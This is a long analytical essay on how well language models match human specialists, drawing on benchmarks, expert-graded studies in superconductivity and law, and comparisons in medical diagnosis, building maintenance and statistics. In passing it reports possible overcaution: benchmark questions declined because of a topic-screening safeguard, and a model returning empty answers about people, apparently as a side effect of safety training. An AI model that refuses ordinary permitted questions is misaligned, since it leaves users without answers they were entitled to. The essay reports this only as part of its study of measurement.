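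Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, but they report no scores from human experts. Most specialists couldn't answer some of the questions either. An Arkansas property lawyer, for example, is unlikely to remember which county a disputed farm was in, and would look it up. AA-Omniscience is therefore a good measure of how many rare facts a model has learned, but not of how the model compares with a practitioner.

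### What models leave out

A test question covers only what the examiner thought to ask. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead told models to list every fact they could about subjects taken from Wikipedia, such as a person, a place or a scientific concept. For each subject, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents, and used software to extract a list of reference facts. Another model then judged precision, the share of the tested model's statements that the documents support, and recall, the share of the reference facts that those statements cover.

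In June 2026 they compared three models on 600 subjects, which they grouped by popularity. Their measure was the number of statements about each subject in Wikidata, a public database: fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. Only about 5 percent of the subjects they had sampled from Wikipedia were in the top band.

| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
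| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 covered far less about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but its statements about the obscure ones were almost as well supported. DeepSeek V3.2 covered about as much as GPT-5.4 at every level of popularity, but more of its statements were unsupported. Nearly half of its statements about the least popular subjects had no support in the documents, compared with 37 percent for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout left out almost everything, regardless of how popular the subject was.

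In the main ranking, on a random sample of subjects, the judge found that the documents supported 84 percent of GPT-5.4's statements and contradicted 7 percent. For DeepSeek V3.2, they supported 55 percent and contradicted 14 percent. The documents didn't settle the rest, so an unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. The judge agreed with human raters about 80 percent of the time.

A bigger problem with the recall figures is that the prompt encouraged shorter lists for obscure subjects. It said that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one as few as five or ten. When the researchers raised these numbers in another experiment, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 21 to 27 percent and its precision fell. Some of the difference in recall between popular and obscure subjects may therefore come from the instructions.

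Recall also depends on how readily a model states what it has learned. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 17 percent on its low reasoning setting and 31 percent on its high one. It listed an average of 11 facts per subject on the low setting and 23 on the high one, and it returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects on low and 15 on high. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people but for no more than 16 subjects of any other type, which Giordano and Razniewski think may be a side effect of safety training. So a fact missing from these lists is weaker evidence of ignorance than a wrong answer to a direct question.

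GPT-5.4 was cautious but still made errors. The researchers invented 100 subjects, such as the Gulf of Varennes, for which the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 also gave the wrong architect and location for an obscure listed house.

### Exams that specialists wrote

An early test in history strongly supported the B+ picture. In December 2024 Jakob Hauser and colleagues presented HiST-LLM, a set of multiple-choice questions based on a database that historians and archaeologists compiled. A typical question asks whether a society had a certain technology or institution in a certain period, and whether the evidence is direct or inferred. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the seven models, scoring 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. It said the ancient Egyptians had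 scale armour about 1,500 years before they did, and that they had a professional standing army in a period when they had none. One of the researchers, Maria del Rio-Chanona, suggested that the model had read so much about the armies of other ancient empires that it extrapolated to Egypt. If so, this was an error of association, like saying Obama was born in Chicago.

Those models are now at least two generations out of date. On newer tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models score between 60 and 90 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Within a single test, the top 15 models can be as little as three percentage points apart.

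GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is one of the few benchmarks with scores for both specialists and outsiders. Artificial Analysis reports that people with PhD-level training in the subject scored 65 percent, while skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent even though they could search the web. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

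Developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, mostly ones that both specialist checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. People with PhDs scored about 70 percent when OpenAI tested them in 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 93 percent in a test by Vals AI, another evaluation company, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026). Models have therefore overtaken the specialists on written science questions of this kind. Artificial Analysis has removed the benchmark from its main index.

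The 93 percent score depends on how refusals are counted. Anthropic ran software that screened questions to Claude Fable 5 for dangerous topics, including biology and chemistry, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, its score fell from 93 to 56 percent and its rank from second to 94th. A biologist could therefore get a worse answer than the benchmark suggests, or no answer, for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

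The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam because they wanted a harder test. Models already scored over 90 percent on popular older ones, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains. Phan, Gatti and colleagues presented the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and its final version has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to the research group Epoch AI. Leading models scored under 10 percent when the exam came out in January 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 53 percent in mid-2026, even though it refused 9 percent of the questions.

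By then there were serious doubts about the answer key. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature and judged about 29 percent of the answers wrong or misleading. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting a fraction of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid. The organisers' own follow-up review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. Even at that lower rate, a specialist who answered every question correctly would score only about 82 percent in those subjects.

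The organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of the original in October 2026. In the first results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64 percent. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original exam.

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so it also helps test the theory. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on reasoning, but only 58 and 50 percent on knowledge. We would expect this gap if training on checkable answers has improved reasoning much faster than recall of rare facts. The two halves may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but the gap is large. Stronger reasoning may also help explain the high scores on GPQA, where a model can often work out the answer from well-documented principles.

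### How choosing hard questions affects the score

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit questions that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not answer. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers, according to Scale AI. Scores at launch were therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected. They showed that experts could still write questions the models got wrong, but not what proportion of expert questions the models would miss.

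This kind of filter also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong official answer, and models can correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of the sound questions and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5 percent of the submissions to about 21 percent of the exam. Human reviewers could catch them, but those for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer fully.

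Scores also fall when easy questions are later removed from a test. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them, because seven leading models solved the other 30 on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 percent on the 40, and would score about 78 percent on the full set if it can also solve the other 30. The company also keeps removing questions that most models get right from AA-Omniscience, so a score of 68 percent on that test doesn't mean that a model knows 68 percent of what specialists know.

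If a question gets into the benchmark because models missed it, low scores on the benchmark can't show that models are weak on specialist material in general, or that accuracy falls as questions become more specialised. GPQA Diamond instead selects questions that specialists answered correctly and outsiders missed, and models do extremely well on it. *Beyond Questions* avoids the problem in another way, by sampling subjects at random within each popularity band. Its results still show a decline for two of the three models, though popularity on Wikidata is only a rough stand-in for how specialised a subject is.

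Hard benchmarks also don't measure how models do on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four related prompts. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but when they had to succeed consistently across a whole group, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers across all models came from visual perception, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that models are reliable on common knowledge. It does show that models with high average scores can still occasionally fail at things any employer would take for granted.

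### Short answers and no search

A benchmark needs answers that a program can mark, usually a name, a number or a choice between options. This format suits rare facts and can also test some kinds of judgement, as in the economics question about the apple and the pear, which has a one-word answer. But an answer as short as a county's name can't show whether a model leaves out important points, and *Beyond Questions* found that omission was GPT-5.4's greatest weakness on obscure subjects. To find omissions in advice about a patient or a contract, a specialist has to read the whole answer.

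The main tests described here also switch search off, but many people use chatbots that can search the web. Such a chatbot might find the judgment in the Arkansas case and name the county, even if the underlying model hasn't memorised it. Closed-book scores therefore understate how well these chatbots do on facts that are easy to find.

These tests remain relevant even when a model can search, because it has to recognise what it is looking for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. The hallucination rate matters too, since a model that is wrongly confident about a fact is less likely to look it up.

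## Specialists grading answers in their own field

In the usual design, specialists write questions from their own field, a chat model answers them, and the specialists grade the answers. This is a more systematic version of what people do when they try a chatbot on their own subject. A specialist who reads a whole answer can find omissions and tell whether it relies on work that the field has abandoned. This kind of grading is slow and expensive, and most of the results described here are for models that developers have since replaced.

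### The first gradings, in 2023

For *Credible Without Credit* (2023), Peskoff and Stewart recruited ten experts from their own networks, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing. Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones. One of the radiologist's common questions was whether imaging can help diagnose traumatic injuries, and a niche one was whether X-rays or ultrasound are better for finding a particular bowel disease in infants. The experts then rated answers from ChatGPT and from YouChat, a chatbot built for search, on scales from 1 to 5.

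Coherence averaged 4.5, but accuracy was uneven. Of the 200 answers, 111 got one of the top two marks for accuracy and 38 got one of the bottom two. Niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower than common ones, which gives little support to the claim that accuracy falls as questions become more specialised. With only ten experts, though, the true gap could be much larger or zero.

Three of the ten experts would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, and none would recommend YouChat. Seven would recommend each chatbot for general questions about their field, one more than would recommend Wikipedia. So most of these experts held something like the B+ picture, and thought the chatbots were good enough for outsiders but not for colleagues. However, nobody checked how outsiders fared with them.

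*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study. It recruited 524 people online who had formal training and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. They wrote 2,177 questions, and 484 of them later graded answers to their own questions, sentence by sentence. The answers came from Bing Chat and from five set-ups of GPT-4 that differed in whether and when they searched for documents.

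The specialists rated just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". In many fields they rated over 85 percent correct, which appears to include those rated "probably correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the graders were reluctant to choose "definitely" because it is hard to be certain of a fact in a short time.

The graders found 87 to 89 percent of GPT-4's answers useful when it answered without searching, compared with 73 to 80 percent for the systems that searched first. These figures leave out questions that a system declined to answer, which favours the systems that searched. GPT-4 declined 23 percent of questions when it worked from Google results and 38 percent when it worked from a smaller archive of web pages.

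One reason was the poor quality of the sources the systems found. For a question about breast cancer, one system retrieved a comment on a blog. About 51 percent of the medical sentences came with sources that the graders did not consider fully reliable. GPT-4's citations from memory were worse. It named plausible websites, such as that of the US National Institutes of Health, but more than 60 percent of the time the cited page was about something else.

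### A panel on superconductivity

If poor sources were the problem, specialists could choose better ones. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach in the physics of high-temperature superconductors. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. In 1986 physicists discovered that some copper-based ceramics, now called cuprates, do this at unexpectedly high temperatures. Physicists still disagree about why, and four decades of experiments have produced many results that seem to contradict one another.

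A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about the field. The team also built a library from the references in 15 review articles and 28 more recent papers. This gave 3,279 papers, and the team used the 1,726 that report experiments. Six systems answered the questions. Four of them, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could search the web. The other two, NotebookLM and a custom system, worked from the library. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and the custom system could also retrieve figures. The team compiled the answers on 12 December 2024, so they are two years old and are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

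The graders did not know which system had written which answer. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (OK) or 2 (good) on four qualities: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and support from evidence. Nine experts graded the answers, each taking some of the questions, and two experts graded the images. A grade counted only if the same expert had graded every system on that question and quality, so a harsh grader could not lower the score of just one system.

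NotebookLM scored significantly higher than each of the other systems for balance, completeness and evidence. All six systems did well on questions with a definite answer, such as at what composition the electronic structure of one cuprate changes shape. The experts found the systems surprisingly competent overall, but unsuitable for serious scholarly work without expert supervision.

One of the harder questions was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, where a material changes phase at absolute zero as something other than temperature varies. In cuprates that is the doping, the number of charge carriers that chemists add or remove by altering the composition. Such a point could explain some of the materials' strange behaviour at higher temperatures.

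The panel expected ten lines of evidence, including electrical resistance that rises in direct proportion to temperature, starting from very low temperatures, and a peak in specific heat (the heat needed to warm the material) at a certain doping. Others include electrons that behave as if their mass were growing without limit, changes in the number of charge carriers, kinks in ultrasound measurements, and an unusually large voltage when one end of a sample is warmer than the other.

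NotebookLM gave one of the two best answers. Its summary listed four points: the resistance, the specific heat, a change in the measurements that physicists use to count charge carriers, and an apparent limit on how fast electrons scatter. The first three roughly match items on the panel's list, but the fourth is not on it. The summary left out the growing mass, the ultrasound and the voltage.

The systems missed key papers that were in the library. These papers reported relevant measurements but did not mention quantum critical points, so software that looks for similar wording passed over them. A physicist would know that the measurements bear on the question even though the papers don't say so. Guo and colleagues describe this as matching text instead of concepts, and they found it in many answers.

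They also found that the systems repeated outdated claims. Early experiments suggested that in some cuprates the electrons pair up in the same way in every direction. Systems cited this evidence but not the later work that revised it, which was also in the library. Systems also presented speculative theories as if the field had accepted them. The four web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints.

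Access to good sources did not prevent hallucination either. NotebookLM attributed one finding about electron pairing to neutron scattering, a technique that cannot measure it and that none of the cited references mention. The systems also could not read graphs. The panel asked how large the vortices in these materials are, expecting a well-known image whose scale bar shows them to be about 100 ångströms across. Neither of the two systems that could display images found the image.

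### What the curated library supplied

The study's most useful result is that a system working from literature that specialists had chosen beat four that relied on the open web. That literature excluded blogs and popular articles and included the experiments needed for a good answer. Choosing sources this way is a practical option for a firm or laboratory that wants better answers, because it requires no new model.

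Some of NotebookLM's lead may have come from its instructions. The team told it to assume a reader with a PhD in physics, prefer experimental results and summarise the major points of view, and gave it a list of materials and technical terms. The request to summarise different views may have helped because the graders gave marks for balance. The paper describes no such instructions for the web systems, which might also have done better with them.

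The custom system is a useful check because it had the same library and a prompt that also asked for different points of view. It scored significantly better on balance than Perplexity and Claude, but not ChatGPT or Gemini. It did not differ significantly from any of the four on completeness. On evidence, the published significance tests imply that it beat Claude but did worse than the other three. The claim in the paper's summary that both library systems outperformed the web systems on key measures is therefore too generous to this one. Guo and colleagues blame its simple method of searching text, which suggests that a good library helps only if the software can find the right papers in it.

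Of the three kinds of depth that specialists may have in mind, the library supplied rare facts and trustworthy sources for them, but not judgement about which experiments bear on a question or which claims later work has overturned. Giving a model every relevant document and then a task it does badly could show whether it lacks facts or unwritten knowledge, and this comes close to that test. NotebookLM did better than the web systems but still fell well short of the panel.

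That doesn't prove the missing judgement was tacit. The team left out nearly half of the papers it collected, including the theoretical ones, and those it kept contained little of the general reference material in which physicists explain how results fit together. The failures may also reflect weak reasoning in the models of 2024. A newer model might work out for itself that it should search for ultrasound or specific heat. While drafting the paper, some of the panel noticed that newer models wrote better text answers, but the team's impression was that they still could not retrieve graphs. The team did not grade these answers, and it says its evaluation is out of date.

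In a follow-up on the same field, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, a separate team (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a model could work out what physicists believe by reading their papers one at a time. They took the most cited tenth of each year's papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025, almost 18,000 in all. Experts refined a list of nine proposed mechanisms and supplied 25 worked examples, and a model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each mechanism. About 5,400 papers supported at least one.

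The totals changed over time in ways that physicists would recognise. Explanations based on crystal vibrations dominated at first, and magnetic explanations gained ground after the discovery of cuprates. Rewording the instructions for a sample of 50 papers hardly changed the scores, but switching to a different model changed them more.

This suggests that models can report fairly consistently what each paper supports, and that adding up the reports gives a sensible history of opinion. That is a different skill from the one the panel found lacking. A tally measures how much published support an idea has, but not how good that support is, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a mechanism with few papers is not necessarily wrong. Choosing highly cited papers helps exclude work that practitioners ignore, such as Joseph Weber's late paper on gravitational waves.

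### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Scientists should be most reliable as graders when the questions are about their own papers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in a retrieval system's answers to 68 questions that two scientists wrote about their own papers. The scientists and the system's developer labelled the errors separately. Of the 49 labels they produced, 20 came from both, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists.

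One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main test, from which the engineers had learned most of what they later improved.

The final scheme has 20 kinds of error in seven groups: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and technical failures. To check it, the team recruited ten more scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a checklist based on the scheme.

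| Error | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Scientists who found it with the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important details | 8 | 1 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The low numbers in the last column seem to mean that most of the scientists had already mentioned the error. The exception is invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers. The single scientist who noticed these unprompted did so because the mistake was in the scientist's own name. (The figure of eight comes from the paper's table, while its text names only five.)

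These specialists were good at noticing errors of substance, including omissions, but they did not check references unless told to. In 2023, Peskoff and Stewart's neuroscientist likewise gave full marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article nobody could find. Specialists' grades may understate how often a model invents its sources.

This study used Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that the team could run on its own computers. It was far behind the best models even when the study came out, so the results are more informative about graders than about current chatbots. They also show that an answer can be mostly true and still not address the question. When asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses. The scientist said, "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made."

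### Legal questions

Law has formal rules for which sources count. Higher courts overrule lower ones, and later decisions replace earlier ones. A model can therefore get the law wrong even when it quotes a genuine source.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how well models knew American federal cases without search. The researchers graded most of the answers without lawyers. For simpler questions, software compared the answer with court records. For harder ones, the researchers asked the same question twice and counted a hallucination if the answers contradicted each other. This second method misses any error that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Together, the two methods let the researchers run more than 800,000 queries, far more than lawyers could have graded.

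"Large Legal Fictions" tested language models on 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court. On questions whose answers could be checked against records, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent. The table gives GPT-4's rates for four of the questions.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
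| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What was the central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all the models and the questions with checkable answers, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts. The first row exaggerates the difference because the prompt included each case's citation, which identifies a Supreme Court case but leaves 94 possible district courts. But GPT-4 was also better at naming the author and stating the holding for Supreme Court cases, which the citation does not reveal. For citations themselves, the pattern was reversed.

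This is roughly what the frequency account predicts, since people write more about Supreme Court decisions. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for about the most prominent tenth, and the models did worst on the oldest and newest cases. One result that doesn't fit is that, among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

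When the researchers asked whether one Supreme Court decision agreed with another, GPT-4 was wrong about 45 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. When they asked about a dissent that a justice had never written, it accepted the false premise 69 percent of the time.

Legal publishers responded to such problems with tools that search their own databases, and one publisher advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions and had graders with legal expertise mark the answers by hand. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools answered badly. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

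Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinating on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42 percent and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, which could search only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, gave an incomplete answer or no answer to over 60 percent. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. They did best on questions with a false premise, which had often misled the earlier models.

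Lawyers have embarrassed themselves in court by citing cases that a chatbot invented, but most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the decision that had struck it down.

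These tools had the same difficulty as the systems in the superconductivity study. A complete library contains superseded documents as well as current ones, and a model that finds both has to determine which to rely on. In law, this knowledge is written down, because publishers flag overruled cases in their databases. Yet Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software suppressed citations to flagged cases after the model had already used them, which would have removed the one clue a lawyer needed to catch the error.

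The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after, so the error rates may no longer be current. Lawyers can still use the examples as a list of things to check.

### Whether the graders agree

All of these results depend on the graders' judgement. Magesh and colleagues tested theirs by having a fourth person regrade 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using only the written instructions. The new grade matched the original for 41 of them, or 85.4 percent. Some matches would happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

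κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The graders' kappa was 0.77, which implies a c of about 0.37. They got about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

This level of agreement is good for such complicated material, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven. Their disagreement may account for a difference of a few percentage points between two tools, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 17 and 33 percent.

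Malaviya and colleagues reviewed samples of the grades in medicine and engineering and agreed with more than 85 percent of them on most measures. But they could see the original grades, which makes agreement more likely. Guo and colleagues don't report how often two members of their panel agreed, an omission that matters more in a field without consensus.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a stricter check used for new benchmarks in medicine and law. An expert writes a question and its answer, a second expert answers it without seeing the first answer, and a third settles any disagreement. This process corrected about 20 percent of the initial annotations, often because a question was ambiguous or lacked a condition.

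The 20 percent refers to questions and reference answers, not to grades that experts gave a model. It is still a reason for caution about the 2023 studies, because the person who wrote a question was usually the only one who judged the answer, and some of the errors these specialists reported may have been flaws in their questions. The 20 percent figure is close to the 18 percent of answers that experts disputed in the review of Humanity's Last Exam.

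Yandex's own model answered 64 percent of the medical questions and 50 percent of the legal ones correctly, as marked by software. These scores aren't a fair measure of what current chatbots know, because the company tested base models rather than chat models and the experts built the questions around errors that models had already made.

Graders can also agree on the facts and still give different marks. Peskoff and Stewart's opera expert asked whether the singer Maria Callas was American. Callas was born in New York to Greek parents and later took Greek citizenship. ChatGPT answered no and got 1 out of 5, but YouChat answered yes and got only 2. The linguist gave a 2 to another answer but acknowledged that some linguists would agree with it. A low mark could mean that the answer was false, or that the grader disagreed with it on a disputed question.

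Results also depend on how much text each grade covers. *ExpertQA* graded individual sentences, while *Hallucination-Free?* failed a whole answer for one false statement. If each sentence independently has a 97 percent chance of being right, 31 percent of 12-sentence answers will contain at least one error, and the second method would count all of those as hallucinations. This may explain part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

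## Models and specialists given the same work

A model's error rate is weak evidence for or against the B+ picture unless specialists do the same work and are graded by the same standard. Graders found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of legal questions, but they did not have lawyers answer the same questions. Lawyers also misread cases, especially when they are in a hurry. The tool would have been the better researcher if lawyers had made errors on 25 percent of the questions, and a far worse one if they had made errors on only 2 percent.

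How a model compares with people also depends on which people researchers recruit. On GPQA, for instance, a model that scored 50 percent would have done better than skilled people from other fields but worse than people with PhD-level training in the subject.

### Diagnosis

The most widely reported win for AI is in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, software that has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possibilities before settling on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

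In an earlier version of this comparison, Microsoft reported in 2025 that MAI-DxO scored 85.5 percent and 21 physicians scored 20 percent. Doctors objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025, *AI vs doctors*). The new study partly answers the objection about textbooks. Physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet scored 36 percent, while those without references scored 22 percent (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). References helped a good deal, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

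The physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners, not the specialists or whole teams that would normally take over cases this hard in a hospital. So the result shows that the system beats the doctors a patient is likely to see first, but not that it beats a haematologist on a rare blood disorder. Specialists could be at most 17 points ahead on the same cases, because the system scored 83 percent.

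A fair test against specialists would be hard to design. No doctor specialises in everything the 304 journal cases cover, so researchers would have to match each case to the right specialist. But assigning a case to a haematologist reveals part of the answer. It might be fairer to let a generalist start each case and refer it to any specialist, then compare the whole process with MAI-DxO.

Two other details affect how far the result applies to ordinary chatbots. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's software added to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The journal publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. That is less likely for the emergency cases, which come from hospital records, and the system's lead was smaller on those cases, though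 still large.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real emergency cases and found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. The researchers were from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In one case, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model correctly suggested from a patient's records that a history of lupus explained the symptoms. Hospital staff had already examined the patient and written those records, so the model did only part of a doctor's job.

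### Industrial maintenance

Models also came out ahead in a much less familiar field. Large buildings have sensors on their chillers, boilers and air handling units, and engineers write rules that raise an alert when the readings suggest a fault. A technician then decides what to inspect. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 of these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each describes the equipment and the readings and asks, for example, for the most likely cause.

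Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions without looking anything up. They averaged 45.0 percent, and the best scored 67.5 percent. The 29 models averaged 56.0 percent, and seven of them beat the best practitioner. The top model scored 80 percent, only five more correct answers out of 40 than the best practitioner. None of the seven leads was statistically significant, but six models did score significantly above the practitioners' average.

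The engineers who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience and professional certifications, but none of the nine practitioners on the panel was certified in fault detection. Three of the nine claimed only "basic familiarity" with the field, and one of those three got the highest score. De Silva and colleagues say they are not claiming that models match certified specialists.

The answer key also shows some signs of trouble. All nine practitioners missed the same 12 questions, though the rules' authors had labelled all 12 "entry-level". If everyone guessed at random among four options, all nine would miss about 7.5 percent of questions, or three in 40. To miss 12, the practitioners must have tended to agree on answers that differed from the key. They may have shared a misconception, or the official answers may have been debatable. One sample question lists "Belts are loose or broken"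 and "Broken Belt" as separate options.

The leading model answered 10 of those 12 questions correctly. De Silva and colleagues noticed that the questions most models got right tended to have answers that shared words with the readings. They tested this on the larger benchmark by replacing words that appeared in both the readings and exactly one option. The four leading models' scores fell by only about two percentage points, so matching words can't explain most of their success.

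The models showed a more serious weakness in a different test, in which the researchers reversed the comparisons in the readings, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the full benchmark, still chose the old answer 63 percent of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24 percent of the questions. The models seem to have recognised the general form of a rule without checking its new wording. Nobody gave practitioners the reversed questions, so some of them might have made the same mistake.

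### Equal averages, unequal errors

Percentages of correct answers count every mistake equally. Suppose a specialist and a model each estimate the cost of ten building repairs. The specialist is wrong by $5,000 every time, while the model is wrong by $1,000 on nine repairs and by $41,000 on the tenth, so both have an average error of $5,000. But a firm that sets aside $20,000 per repair for surprises can cover all of the specialist's errors, while the model's largest error would cost it more than twice its reserve.

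The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread around their average, is zero for the specialist and $12,000 for the model. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. It is $5,000 for the specialist and $13,000 for the model.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured errors in this way on a common statistical task, estimating a treatment's effect from data in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. If sicker patients were more likely to get a drug, for example, a simple comparison could make the drug look harmful. In 2016 a conference invited statisticians to write a single program to estimate such effects in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The contestants never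 saw the datasets and worked only from written instructions.

Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians entered. A decade later, Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model specialised for programming, and had it write 20 separate programs. They scored each program by

RMSE = √( (1/7,700) × Σ ((estimated effect − true effect) / s)² )

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset. Dividing by s puts all the datasets on the same scale. Statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.8 on this scale large.

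Three of the model's 20 programs did not run. Five of the 17 that did had RMSEs of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. Eight others did about as well as the middle of the original field, and none matched the best entries. The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 across the statisticians' entries and about 58 billion across the model's. Without the two worst programs, the model's standard deviation was still 709.

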